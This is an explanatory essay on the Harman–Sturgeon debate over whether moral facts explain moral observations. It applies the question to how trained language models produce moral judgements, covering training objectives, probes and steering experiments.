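# Do Moral Facts Explain Moral Observations? The Harman–Sturgeon Debate and What Trained Models Learn

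## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Harman–Sturgeon debate is about whether moral facts, such as the fact that an act is wrong, help to explain anything that people observe, believe or do. It belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts do not seem to explain any of these things, and Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that they often do. Both were writing about people, but the same question now arises for language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and also produce moral judgements.

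Harman's central example comes from *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of his book *The Nature of Morality* (1977). Someone rounds a corner, sees children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks "that's wrong". Harman counts an immediate judgement, made without conscious reasoning, as an observation, and this one is a moral observation because its content is moral. Part of the explanation for it is that the cat was on fire and she saw it, and part is her moral upbringing. The question is whether the wrongness of the act is also part of the explanation. Harman thought that her psychology and the non-moral facts were enough to explain her judgement.

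Now put a language model in her place. A user types a short description of the same act and asks about it, and the model returns the word "wrong". An explanation of that output will mention the words of the description and the training that fixed how the model responds to such words. Again one can ask whether it should also mention the wrongness. (Calling the output a judgement implies nothing about whether the model understands or feels anything.)

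Judging from a description does not by itself set the model apart from a human observer. In another of Harman's examples, a doctor could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy one for his organs. Readers judge this case from a written description, and Harman treats their immediate verdict just as he treats the verdict on the cat. The larger difference between the model and a person is how each came to make such judgments.

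### What moral facts would be, if there are any

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts must hold independently of what anyone thinks.

Naturalist realists say that moral facts are natural facts, which usually means facts of the kind that scientific methods can uncover. The stock example is the view that goodness is pleasure, though few naturalists defend a view this simple. There is also little agreement on what "natural" means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006). Sturgeon is one of the Cornell realists, who hold that moral properties are natural, that no definition reduces them to other properties, and that people know them partly through what those properties explain.

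Non-naturalist realists hold that moral properties exist but are neither identical with natural properties nor reducible to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* treats G. E. Moore's 1903 account of goodness as the model case. Joshua Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, points out that if natural events have no non-natural causes, then non-natural moral facts do not cause anything in nature, including anyone's beliefs.

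On mind-dependent views, there are moral facts, but they hold because of someone's attitudes, aims or responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but whose being worth $1,000 depends on what people think it is worth. Realists also accept that minds matter to morality. Burning the cat is wrong partly because the cat feels pain, and pain is mental. But on a mind-dependent view, the wrongness of causing such pain also depends on how people regard it, or would regard it under better conditions. Mind-dependent facts can still explain things, as the diamond's price explains why its owner insures it.

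Nihilists, in Harman's usage, deny that there are moral facts, moral truths or moral knowledge. One kind of nihilist, the error theorist, thinks that people who call an act wrong are trying to state a fact and always fail, much as an atheist regards talk of God's love. Another kind, the non-cognitivist, thinks these people are expressing a feeling or issuing something like a command, rather than trying to state a fact.

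### Inference to the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation means accepting a claim because it belongs to the best available explanation of what one observes. Harman used the term as the title of a 1965 article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example. Someone comes into the kitchen in the morning, finds a plate with crumbs on it, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton, and concludes that a housemate had a snack in the night. The evidence does not prove it, because a burglar could have stopped to eat or a housemate could have staged the scene. But those explanations are contrived, and a snack explains the mess better.

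Philosophers usually say that one explanation is better than another if it is simpler, more general or a better fit with well-established theories, but they have no settled account of how to weigh these criteria. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, also worried that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot. And new evidence can overturn the conclusion, as a forced back door would in the kitchen example.

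The argument about moral facts runs this reasoning in reverse. Suppose the housemate adds that a ghost approved of the snack. The ghost's approval is consistent with the crumbs, but the crumbs would look the same without it. The approval is explanatorily idle (it contributes nothing to the best explanation of anything observed), and most people would drop it. Schechter, who applies this principle to moral facts, states it more carefully. If we are justified in thinking that a property plays no part in the best explanation of our total evidence, and the evidence does not itself entail that anything has the property, then we lose any justification we had for believing that anything has it.

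They could do so through moral explanations, which cite a moral fact to explain a non-moral event or a belief. One of Sturgeon's examples is "Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved." Some philosophers reject the principle instead. David Enoch, whose view Schechter discusses, argues that a belief can also be justified because people cannot do without it when they deliberate about what to do, whether or not it explains anything.

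### Supervenience

Moral supervenience is the claim that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. Grades work similarly. If two students hand in the same essay, word for word, and one deserves an A and the other a C, something else must differ, such as one student having copied the other. Likewise, if one burning of a cat is wrong, then another that matches it in the pain, the motives, the consequences and everything else non-moral is wrong too.

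The principle holds in only one direction, since very different acts can all be wrong. It also leaves open which non-moral differences matter. Most philosophers accept it, but not all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gideon Rosen and Kit Fine think that moral principles hold with a weaker kind of necessity than supervenience requires.

Wherever there is a moral fact, there are also non-moral facts that suffice for it, and these are always available as a rival explanation. When an onlooker sees children laughing as they hurt an animal and judges the act wrong, the wrongness might explain the judgement, or the animal's pain and the children's laughter might. No experiment can remove the wrongness while keeping the pain and the laughter. The same limit applies to work on models, because no researcher can write complete descriptions of two acts that differ only in wrongness.

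### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, often many billions of them. Developers first collect a corpus, a body of text drawn from websites, books, forums and the like. Software breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next, and training scores it on the one that actually does:

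loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Setting the cat on fire was cruel". If the model gives "cruel" a probability of 0.02 at that point, the loss is about 3.9, using natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. An algorithm calculates how a slight change to each weight would alter the loss, then shifts the weights to lower it, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the weights to improve, which at this stage is accuracy in predicting the next token.

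The corpus is full of people praising, blaming, excusing and complaining. A model cannot predict such text well unless it continues stories of cruelty differently from stories of kindness, even though nothing in the formula refers to right or wrong.

After this stage the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They commonly begin by training it to imitate sample answers, then collect preferences between pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person marks the better answer, or a second model does so by applying a written list of principles. In one common method, developers fit a scoring model to many such comparisons and adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Moral views can affect this objective more directly than the earlier one, because people often prefer an answer, or write a principle, on moral grounds.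 When the finished model labels the burning "wrong", the original corpus, the later preferences, or both may have influenced the label.

### Representations, probes and steering

A model produces a word from text by computing long lists of numbers, one layer after another. These numbers are its internal activity. An internal representation is a pattern in that activity that varies with some feature of the text and affects what the model produces. In a moral representation, that feature is moral content. Researchers need different tools to test whether a pattern varies with the feature and whether it affects the output.

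A linear probe tests whether the activity varies with the content. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the model's internal activity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), the researchers took sentences expressing one of six kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, a division from a psychological account called Moral Foundations Theory) and paired them with matched neutral sentences. They ran each sentence through a model and, at each of 16 layers, averaged the activity over the sentence. That left a list of 2,048 numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results along with a constant *b*, and classifies the sentence as moral if the total is above zero:

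*w* · *h* + *b* > 0

Training finds the weights *w* that best sort the examples. Scaling *w* to length one gives a direction in the space of possible activity. Each model has one direction for each of six concerns at each of 16 layers, or 96 in total.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can recover the information. But in a space of 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 2,049 points into any two groups, barring special alignments, so a probe proves little until it succeeds on sentences left out of its training. Even then, its success may depend on something that accompanies moral content, such as emotional vocabulary. The model also may not use the information that the probe recovers, just as a tree does not use the record of dry summers that a forester can read in its rings.

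Steering experiments help test whether a model uses the information it encodes. A researcher takes a direction, often one found with a probe, adds some multiple of it to the model's activity partway through the computation, and looks at how the output changes. If adding it makes the model call harmless acts wrong, and subtracting it makes the model approve of cruel ones, then activity along that direction can affect the output. But the model may not rely on that direction in ordinary operation. Adding a large multiple can take the activity far outside the range that real text produces, and the direction may represent general negativity rather than anything moral. Finding no effect is also inconclusive, because the same information may be present elsewhere in the model.

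Neither method settles exactly what a pattern represents. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a model that has internalised a structured moral framework with one engaged in "moral mimicry", which matches the wording of its training text without a stable underlying organisation. But even a stable, well-organised pattern could vary with what people call wrong rather than with what is wrong, and a corpus of human writing offers few chances to tell the two apart.

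### Existence, explanation and representation

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether moral facts exist, whether they explain anything, and whether a model represents them. The only strict entailment among them is that moral facts must exist if they explain anything. If the wrongness of burning the cat explains somebody's judgement, for example, then burning the cat is wrong.

A fact can exist without helping to explain any observation. Harman's example is the average American citizen. Facts about the average citizen never help explain what anyone observes about a particular American, but they are still facts, because they can be defined in terms of facts about actual citizens. Moral facts might be real in a similarly derivative way, or in the way non-naturalists propose, and still explain no observation. Concluding that moral facts don't exist because they explain no observations therefore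 requires a further premise. Schechter's version of the challenge concludes only that belief in moral facts lacks justification.

What a model represents is a separate question from whether moral facts exist. A model trained on horoscopes may well develop internal patterns that vary with star signs and affect its output, but those patterns wouldn't be evidence that the stars govern people's lives. An error theorist can therefore accept that a model has moral representations. A realist can also accept that some model has none, since a model trained only on records of chess games would have no representation of cats, even though cats exist.

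Whether moral facts help explain a model's output is also a separate question from whether the model represents morality. If Sturgeon is right that the badness of slavery helps explain the rise of opposition to it, then abolitionists wrote what they did partly because slavery was so bad. Once their writing entered the training text, that moral fact became part of the history of the model's output, even if the model contains only an association between the words "slavery" and "wrong". If Harman is right, a model might still have a rich and orderly moral representation on which its output depends, but the psychology of the people who wrote and rated its training text could account for both the representation and the output.

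## Why did Harman think moral facts explain none of our observations?

Harman begins by asking whether anyone can test moral principles against the world, as scientists test theirs. His sample principle is that, given a choice between five people living and one dying or one living and five dying, you should always save the five. He first imagines six accident victims in an emergency room. One is so badly hurt that saving him would take all the doctor's resources, and the other five would die. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle. He then imagines a healthy patient, in Room 306 for routine tests, whose organs could save five others. Cutting him up seems plainly wrong, so the principle fails.

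Both tests compare a principle with people's feelings about imagined cases. Physicists run thought experiments too, relying on a sense of what should happen that comes from long work with their theories. But they can also run real experiments, and Harman asks whether ethics has any equivalent.

### The onlooker and the physicist

Harman thinks all observation depends on theory. To see children setting fire to a cat, a person must know what children, cats, gasoline and burning are. Someone without those concepts would see something else in the same pattern of light. A person with moral concepts can see just as directly that the act is wrong. If what she sees conflicts with a principle she holds, she has to give up one or the other, as a scientist does when a reading conflicts with a theory. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 5 Harman, "Ethics and Observation"* (2009) points out that Harman does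 not argue that we can observe only what happened, never what ought to have happened.

Saying that ethics has observations of its own therefore does not answer Harman. Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, quotes the Cornell realist Richard Boyd, who asked what plays the role in moral reasoning that observation plays in science, and answered "Observation". Harman could accept that answer and still doubt what moral observations are evidence of.

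Harman compares the onlooker with a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which a passing charged particle leaves a visible trail. The physicist sees a trail and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." Only someone with his training would think this, but the thought is still evidence for his theory, because the best explanation of why he had it includes a proton that left the trail he saw. If his training and expectations explained the thought equally well by themselves, it would not be evidence of a proton.

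The onlooker's judgement seems to need less. Once the explanation mentions the fire and her moral sensibility, which she probably owes to her upbringing much as a model owes its responses to training, adding that the act really is wrong does not seem to improve it. The argument of *Ethics and observation* can be set out like this:

1. All observation depends on theory, in physics and in ethics alike, so people make moral observations just as they make physical ones.
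2. The fact that someone made an observation is evidence for a theory only if the theory helps to explain why she made it.
3. The best explanation of the physicist's judgement includes a proton.
4. The onlooker's moral sensibility and the non-moral facts explain her judgement at least as well as any explanation that adds the wrongness of the act.
5. Other moral observations are like hers.
6. So moral observations are evidence about the people who make them, and not evidence for moral theories.

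Harman is more cautious than this list suggests. He writes that moral facts "seem" irrelevant and that ethics "appears" to differ from science.

Harman's claim about the onlooker must be that explanations citing moral facts are never better than their best rivals. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) point out that he cannot just mean that some explanation of her judgement leaves moral facts out. Some explanation of the physicist's judgement leaves out protons, so the argument would then support scepticism about physics too.

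A trained physicist can stare at an empty chamber for an hour without thinking that a proton has gone by. His training is the same when a trail appears, so something in the chamber must explain why the thought comes then, even if he is wrong about what it was. This answers an objection suggested by teaching notes from Pomona College, that the physicist's psychology might be enough to explain his observation, since experiments have seemed to confirm many physical theories that later turned out to be false. Something in the world also explains the timing of the onlooker's thought, but the fire seems to be enough. Harman sees no way for the wrongness of the act to affect her eyes or ears.

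The Pomona notes also offer some evidence for Harman's view. In a letter of about 1645, an officer besieged in the English Civil War described tying lighted matches to dogs, cats and worn-out horses and driving them at the enemy, and called this "recreation". The notes concede that he may have enjoyed the enemy's confusion rather than the animals' pain. Even if he enjoyed their pain, the letter would show only that people with different sensibilities react differently to the same cruelty. People without a physicist's training do not see protons in vapour trails either, and nobody concludes that protons play no part in explaining the trails.

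### What she observes and her observing it

"Observation" can mean either what someone observes or the event of observing it. When the onlooker thinks "that's wrong", what she observes is that the act is wrong, and her observing it is an event in her mind at a particular moment. The act is wrong because it causes unnecessary suffering and causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, so a moral principle can help explain what she observes. But the principle does not seem to help explain why she had the thought.

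Harman's argument is about what explains the event of someone making a moral observation. Suppose a man brought up to think left-handed writing is wicked sees a girl pick up a pen in her left hand and immediately thinks "that's wrong". If the supposed wrongness of her act counted as evidence, his principle would be confirmed, because it would explain why the act was wrong. Almost any moral outlook could be confirmed this way, by the judgments it leads people to make. Asking why the man had the thought is more revealing, because his upbringing explains it whether or not left-handed writing is wrong.

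In physics, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the physicist's thought. In ethics, the principle explains why burning the cat is wrong, but the wrongness does not seem to explain the burning or anything else that reaches the onlooker's senses.

Harman considers one case in which an act's wrongness might explain an observation. If the children burn the cat because doing so is wrong, the wrongness would explain the fire, and the fire would explain the onlooker's judgement. Harman replies that the children's belief that the act is wrong explains why they do it, and that its actual wrongness seems irrelevant. Presumably they would have lit the match even if that belief had been mistaken.

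This reply leaves open why the children believe that burning a cat is wrong. If the wrongness of cruelty helped explain their belief, it would indirectly help explain the fire. So Harman has to say of the children, as he does of the onlooker, that their moral beliefs come from their psychology and upbringing and that the truth of those beliefs adds nothing to the explanation.

### Why mathematics does better

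Harman thinks observations support mathematics indirectly, because scientists need it to explain what they observe. Physicists, for example, need equations to work out a particle's momentum from the curve of its trail in a magnetic field. He thinks scientists never seem to need moral principles in the same way. If he objected to moral facts only on the grounds that they cannot be seen or affect anyone's eyes, his objection would count equally against arithmetic, since the same is true of numbers.

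A moral fact would pass Harman's test if the best explanation of something people observe had to mention it, even if the fact did not act on anyone's senses. Harman allows for indirect connections in science too. Some hypotheses about black holes, for example, cannot be tested directly because no signal comes out of a black hole.

This defence of mathematics, associated with W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam, has limits. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane (2015) notes that it does not seem to cover higher set theory, which Quine dismissed as "mathematical recreation". Clarke-Doane also distinguishes justifying beliefs from explaining why they are reliable. The usefulness of mathematics in physics may help justify mathematical beliefs, but it does not explain how mathematicians' beliefs come to match the facts about numbers. On this reading, Harman's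 contrast shows at most that experience can justify mathematical beliefs but not moral ones. That will not worry a realist like W. D. Ross, who thought that basic moral truths are evident on reflection.

### Colours, averages and a way out

In the book's second chapter, Harman considers a short argument for nihilism. Its first premise is that moral hypotheses never help explain why anyone observes anything. Its second is that people can have evidence only for hypotheses that sometimes do. The conclusion is that nobody has evidence for any moral opinion. Harman rejects the argument because the second premise is too strong. For example, a census can support claims about the average American, even though those claims explain nobody's observations.

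Colours might reduce to other facts. Scientists might explain why a lemon looks yellow by citing its surface, the light it reflects and the viewer's nervous system, without mentioning that the lemon is yellow. The lemon would still have a colour, but that colour would be nothing over and above those other facts. If moral facts reduce to natural facts in a similar way, then evidence for the natural facts can be evidence for the moral ones.

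Harman considers reducing moral facts to facts about functions and interests. A good watch keeps accurate time, and its accuracy explains why it keeps agreeing with the radio. Its goodness may consist in facts of that kind, even if no one would cite its goodness to explain the agreement. People can also be good in a role, and Harman says that a thief ought to wear gloves. Perhaps, then, people ought to do whatever serves the relevant interests.

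The patient in Room 306 is a problem for this proposal because most people think the doctor should spare him, even though killing him to save the five dying patients would satisfy more interests. A defender of the reduction would have to say which interests count and how much, and Harman can indicate this only vaguely. He does not think this vagueness refutes the reduction, since people often cannot say exactly what makes one teacher better than another, but it may still be a fact that one is better.

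Harman is also unconvinced by the open question argument, which some philosophers use against every reduction of moral facts to natural ones. They argue that having a natural property cannot be the same thing as being what one ought to do, because someone can agree that an act has the property and still sensibly ask whether anyone ought to do it. Harman answers that a person who knows no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though water is H2O.

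Even so, he thinks moral facts are worse off than either colours or the average American. Nobody can say exactly which physical facts a colour consists in, but people keep citing colours because it makes their explanations simpler. Something looks green, for example, because it is yellow and the light is blue. The average American never explains an observation, but anyone can define the average precisely. Nobody has a precise definition of wrongness in natural terms. Harman also sees no point, even a practical one, in explaining the onlooker's judgement by the wrongness of the act, because it always seems more accurate to cite her moral views. (Sturgeon would later dispute that.)

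### A challenge, not a denial

Harman's second chapter concludes only that it "remains problematic" whether people have any reason to believe in moral facts. Readers often take him to be arguing that morality is subjective or that there are no moral facts, and the Pomona College notes begin by saying that he tries to show that ethics is subjective. But later in the same book, he writes that "there is empirical evidence that there are (relational) moral facts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Does either moral realism or moral anti-realism explain the phenomena better than the other?* quotes this line and interprets his argument as a challenge to anyone who believes in moral facts to explain how they relate to the non-moral facts that already seem to explain everything, how people know about moral facts, and why moral facts matter to what people do.

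A relational moral fact holds relative to something, such as a set of moral demands. In *What is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) compares wrongness with being tall. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. Harman's moral judgement relativism holds that "wrong" is similarly incomplete unless a morality is specified. He distinguishes this view about meaning from two others. Normative relativism holds that two people can be subject to different moral demands without any more basic shared demand that explains the difference. Meta-ethical relativism holds that two conflicting judgements about the same case can both be right. Harman says he is inclined to accept all three.

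Harman's relativism gives him a way to meet his own challenge. MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) summarises his argument for it roughly as follows. A person is subject to a moral demand only if it would be rational for her to accept it. People can rationally differ even in the most basic demands they accept, so they can be subject to different basic demands. On Harman's view, a person's reasons depend on her aims and goals. Since people's aims explain much of what they do, moral facts that consist partly in facts about aims do not look mysterious. The onlooker's psychology would then partly constitute some moral facts, as well as partly explain her judgement.

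But this may not be the kind of wrongness she had in mind. If one person calls abortion wrong and another denies it, they seem to disagree. Yet if each is speaking relative to a different morality, both may be right and they may not disagree. Harman discusses this objection in the 1978 paper and credits it to the philosopher C. L. Stevenson.

Harman's argument about observation does not establish relativism. A utilitarian who identifies rightness with maximising happiness can reply that happiness explains much of what people do. Realists who reject reduction have a harder time. Cornell realists such as Sturgeon have to show that moral facts explain something. Schechter argues that the challenge is strongest against non-naturalists, who usually hold that moral facts cause nothing in nature. Harman doubts that anyone has reasons independent of their aims, and he thinks that Kant, who believed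 in such reasons, never showed how reason could supply them. But in his 1986 reply to Sturgeon, he still suspected that some reduction of moral facts might be available.

### Does evidence have to run through explanation?

The argument so far relies on the premise that an observation is evidence only for what helps to explain it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *What's your evidence?* (2005) gives a simple counterexample. If Smith stays out in the sun all day, that is evidence that he will be sunburnt tomorrow. But the sunburn would be a result of his staying out, not an explanation for it.

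McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, rejects the general view that confirmation is the converse of explanation. Without that view, she argues, moral principles can be tested and confirmed as scientific principles can. Even realists who think that moral facts are necessary, cause nothing and can be known by reflection alone can accept this. She still thinks that moral explanations differ from certain kinds of non-moral explanation, but she regards the difference as metaphysical and holds that it does not prevent observations from supporting moral claims.

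Her earlier book, *Moral Knowledge*, gives an example of how such support might work, which Wilkinson (2021) describes in a review. Ted believes that same-sex relationships are wrong and that his co-worker Fred is a good person. When he discovers that Fred is in a same-sex relationship, it seems reasonable for him to become less sure that such relationships are wrong.

The example is easy to put in terms of probability. Let *M* be Ted's moral belief and *O* his discovery about Fred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ted starts out 70% confident in *M*. He thinks there is a 2% chance that Fred would be in such a relationship if *M* were true, and a 10% chance if it were false. Then, by Bayes' theorem:

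Pr(*M* | *O*) = (0.02 × 0.7) / (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3) ≈ 0.32

What Ted has learned about Fred's life should lower his confidence that the relationships are wrong from 70% to about 32%. It therefore confirms the moral claim that they are not wrong.

The obvious worry is that Ted's other beliefs, rather than his discovery, support the moral claim. Phillips (2020), in another review of *Moral Knowledge*, finds McGrath's case persuasive but notes that the discovery bears on the moral claim only because Ted assumes that Fred would not regularly do something seriously wrong. Wilkinson thinks the example is really one of moral testimony: Ted learns what Fred thinks from Fred's conduct and defers to him as a good judge. According to Ballivian (2020), in *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?*, McGrath replies to the general worry that observations support scientific theories only against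 background assumptions too.

Ballivian suspects that Ted relies on a special "bridge principle" linking the observation to the moral conclusion, and doubts that scientific hypotheses need anything like it. I think this overstates the difference between moral and scientific hypotheses.

A physicist also has to assume that trails of a certain shape come from protons, and Harman grants that people who already accept a moral principle can treat what they see as evidence that an act is wrong. The difference he cares about is how these assumptions are supported. The physicist's assumption belongs to a theory that explains the trails. Ted assumes that Fred's conduct is a guide to what is wrong, and the natural defense is that Fred notices when things are wrong and avoids them. But then wrongness would help explain what Fred does, which Harman doubts. If wrongness has no such influence on Fred,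 Ted needs some other reason to think that Fred's sensibility matches the moral truth.

McGrath's example and the sunburn show that a particular observation can support a claim without being explained by it. They are less damaging to Schechter's version of the principle, which concerns the best explanation of people's total evidence rather than of a single observation. Although tomorrow's sunburn explains nothing yet, past sunburns explain a lot of red and peeling skin. Schechter's version also lets people start with justified moral beliefs that they did not infer from any explanation. Those beliefs are threatened only if wrongness, depravity, injustice and other moral properties explain nothing at all.

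## How did Sturgeon reply, and does his counterfactual test work?

In *Moral Explanations* (1985), Sturgeon argues that people often cite moral facts to explain what others do and believe, and that Harman gives no good reason to think these explanations fail. Harman can accept a historian's claim that Quakers campaigned against slavery because they thought it sinful, since that explanation involves only their belief. A moral explanation would be that they campaigned partly because slavery really was wrong.

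Harman's argument was about immediate judgements like the onlooker's, but Sturgeon thinks it commits Harman to a much broader claim. He makes this point in "Moral Explanations Defended", his chapter in *Contemporary Debates in Moral Theory*, edited by Dreier (2006). Suppose a man's depravity led him to commit atrocities, and news of them led someone to judge him depraved. Then his depravity helps to explain that judgement. If Sturgeon is right, Harman has to deny that moral facts explain anyone's conduct, or any other non-moral fact.

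### Four examples

In Sturgeon's best-known example, the moral fact is Hitler's depravity, which helps explain why he ordered the extermination of the Jews. It also helps explain why people now believe he was depraved, because they know what he did.

Another example comes from the winter of 1846–47, when snow trapped the Donner Party, a group of emigrants, in the Sierra Nevada. Passed Midshipman Woodworth of the US Navy was in charge of a rescue, and many people died who might have lived. The historian Bernard DeVoto thought Woodworth was "just no damned good". Sturgeon agrees, and thinks this moral fact about Woodworth helps explain both the deaths and DeVoto's opinion of him.

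Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) describes Woodworth as vain, indecisive, unwilling to follow through and indifferent to the people he was there to help. A defender of Harman will say that these traits explain the deaths, and that adding "and he was a bad person" contributes nothing. Sturgeon answers that these traits are what made him a bad person. A student in the Pomona class suspected that this makes the explanation true by definition. But on Sturgeon's view, the link between the traits and the badness is more like the link between water and H2O, which people have to discover and could be wrong about.

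The slavery example is about a whole movement. Slavery is ancient, but widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in British and French America, and later in the United States, was much worse than earlier forms of slavery or slavery in Latin America. The moral fact is that some forms of slavery were worse than others, and it helps explain when and where people turned against slavery.

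In the last example, which is Harman's, the moral fact is that burning the cat is wrong, and the non-moral fact is that the onlooker judges it wrong.

Of the four, the slavery explanation is the most informative. Saying that Hitler committed atrocities because he was depraved can sound like describing the atrocities again. But if the badness of slavery drove the opposition to it, there should have been more opposition where slavery was worse, and historians can check that. They might undermine the explanation by showing that plantations in Brazil were just as brutal, or that the spread of evangelical religion fits the pattern of opposition better.

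### Running the test on the cat

Harman says that whether the act is really wrong seems irrelevant to explaining why the onlooker judges it wrong. Sturgeon proposes a way to check this. If a fact is irrelevant to an outcome, it is natural to think that the outcome would have happened without it, and that we could have explained the outcome just as well. So if Harman is right, the onlooker would have judged the act wrong even if it had not been wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains that this "even if" can be understood in two ways, which give opposite results.

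Sturgeon thinks it is more natural to ask what the children would have been doing if they had not been doing wrong. The act is wrong because it is pointlessly cruel, so they would have been doing something that was not cruel, such as petting the cat. The onlooker would then probably not have thought "that's wrong", so her judgement does depend on whether the act is wrong.

The test gives the same result for the other examples. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that led to his orders, and he would not have given them. If slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly.

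Some observers fail this test. Suppose a man hates children and assumes that any who are having fun must be doing something wrong. He would have thought "that's wrong" even if they had been petting the cat, so the wrongness of burning it does not explain his judgement. The result also depends on how we imagine the act being innocent. If the children had been burning a lifelike toy, even a sensitive onlooker might have had the same thought. In 2006, Sturgeon claimed only that someone in her position "might well not" have thought the act wrong.

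Alternatively, we could keep the fire, the pain and the laughter exactly as they are and remove only the wrongness. Sturgeon grants that the onlooker would still judge the act wrong, since everything she sees would be the same. But because moral facts supervene on nonmoral ones, we can imagine such a case only by supposing that our basic moral views are badly mistaken.

Sturgeon then applies the same reasoning to the physicist. If the vapour trail and her training were the same, but her theory were badly mistaken and trails like this did not come from protons, she would still think "There goes a proton."

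| | Let what the observer sees change | Keep what the observer sees the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | No wrongness, so no cruelty, so probably no judgement | No wrongness, but the same fire and pain, so the same judgement |
| Proton | No proton, so no trail, so no judgement | No proton, but the same trail, so the same judgement |

Harman needs a test that protons pass and wrongness fails. He gets that result only if he lets the vapor trail change when he supposes there was no proton, but holds the fire fixed when he supposes the act wasn't wrong.

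Sturgeon's 2006 chapter describes this as a choice between standards. If we want the explanation least likely to be mistaken, we should mention only the trail and the physicist's training, not the proton. If we are willing to trust a reasonable physical theory to fit her judgement into a wider picture of the world, we can include the proton. By the same standard, we can include wrongness in the explanation of a moral judgement if we are willing to trust a reasonable moral outlook.

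The parallel is imperfect because the proton produces the trail, but the wrongness does not produce the fire. If we suppose the trail is there without the proton, something else must have left it, and the physicist can look for that cause, for example by checking how the trail bends in a magnetic field. If we suppose the fire and the pain are there without the wrongness, there is nothing further to look for.

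Sturgeon grants part of this difference, namely that the moral theory behind an observation normally connects a moral fact with the features it depends on, while scientific theories do not always work that way. But he thinks the question of how people acquire the necessary background knowledge is the same in both cases. He may be right, but the difference still matters when we ask whether the wrongness has any effect.

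### Does the test beg the question?

Anyone who runs the test has to take some moral claims for granted. When Sturgeon says that Hitler would not have ordered the extermination if he had not been depraved, he assumes that only a depraved person would give such an order. A thoroughgoing moral sceptic will not accept this, just as a convinced atheist will reject any explanation that mentions God's activity. The test does beg the question against such a sceptic.

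But Harman's argument is meant to give us a reason to doubt moral facts, so he cannot start by assuming there are none. To find out whether wrongness would explain anything, we have to suppose that some acts are wrong and have some idea which ones. We do the same with protons. Nobody could say what would have happened in the chamber without a proton unless they assumed something about what protons do.

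But people with terrible moral theories can run the test too. The man who was brought up to think left-handed writing is wicked would say that if the girl had not been doing wrong, she would have picked up the pen in her right hand, and he would have thought nothing of it. Sturgeon can reply that left-handed writing isn't wrong, so there was no wrongness to explain the man's judgement. That is true, but we did not learn it from the test. We can use the test to work out what moral facts would explain if a given moral theory were true, but the reasons for accepting the theory have to come from somewhere else.

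*Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism* (Viggiano 2007) gives a more precise account of when background beliefs make a test worthless. Suppose a physicist wants to test whether a certain gas emits protons under certain laboratory conditions, and she already believes a more general principle that implies it does. If she sets up the conditions and announces a proton as soon as she sees that they hold, she has checked the claim only against her other beliefs. She needs evidence of the proton besides the fact that the conditions hold, such as a vapour trail.

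The onlooker is uncomfortably similar to the physicist who does not wait for a trail. Suppose she wants to test the principle that burning cats for fun is wrong, and she sees children doing it. She judges it wrong because she already believes that cruelty is wrong, and nothing in her case corresponds to the trail. Viggiano thinks that Harman's demand is legitimate and that naturalists cannot simply dismiss it, but he does not think it defeats them.

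Sturgeon agrees that a moral observation can give knowledge only to someone who already has some moral knowledge. To explain how anyone gets started, he says that people begin with many moral views, and it does not much matter where they got them. They adjust these views to fit one another and the empirical evidence, a process that John Rawls called the search for reflective equilibrium. If the views they began with were close enough to the truth, this process can become reliable enough to produce knowledge.

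Sturgeon gives the same account of physics and believes the process is reliable in both fields, but he defers the argument for its reliability. He needs that argument because a physicist can cite a long record of successful predictions as evidence that physics started close enough to the truth, and it is less clear what a moralist can cite.

### Moral facts as by-products

Harman answered Sturgeon in *Moral Explanations of Natural Facts*, published in a 1986 supplement to *The Southern Journal of Philosophy*. He objected that moral facts could satisfy the counterfactual test without explaining anything, because they might be epiphenomenal, meaning that they are by-products of natural facts and have no effects of their own. In the case of the cat:

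wrongness of the act ← cruelty of the act → onlooker's judgement

If wrongness is a by-product, the cruelty makes the act wrong and also causes the judgement, but the wrongness causes nothing. It would still be true that if the act had not been wrong, it would not have been cruel, and the onlooker would not have condemned it. So we should expect the result Sturgeon got when he let the natural features change.

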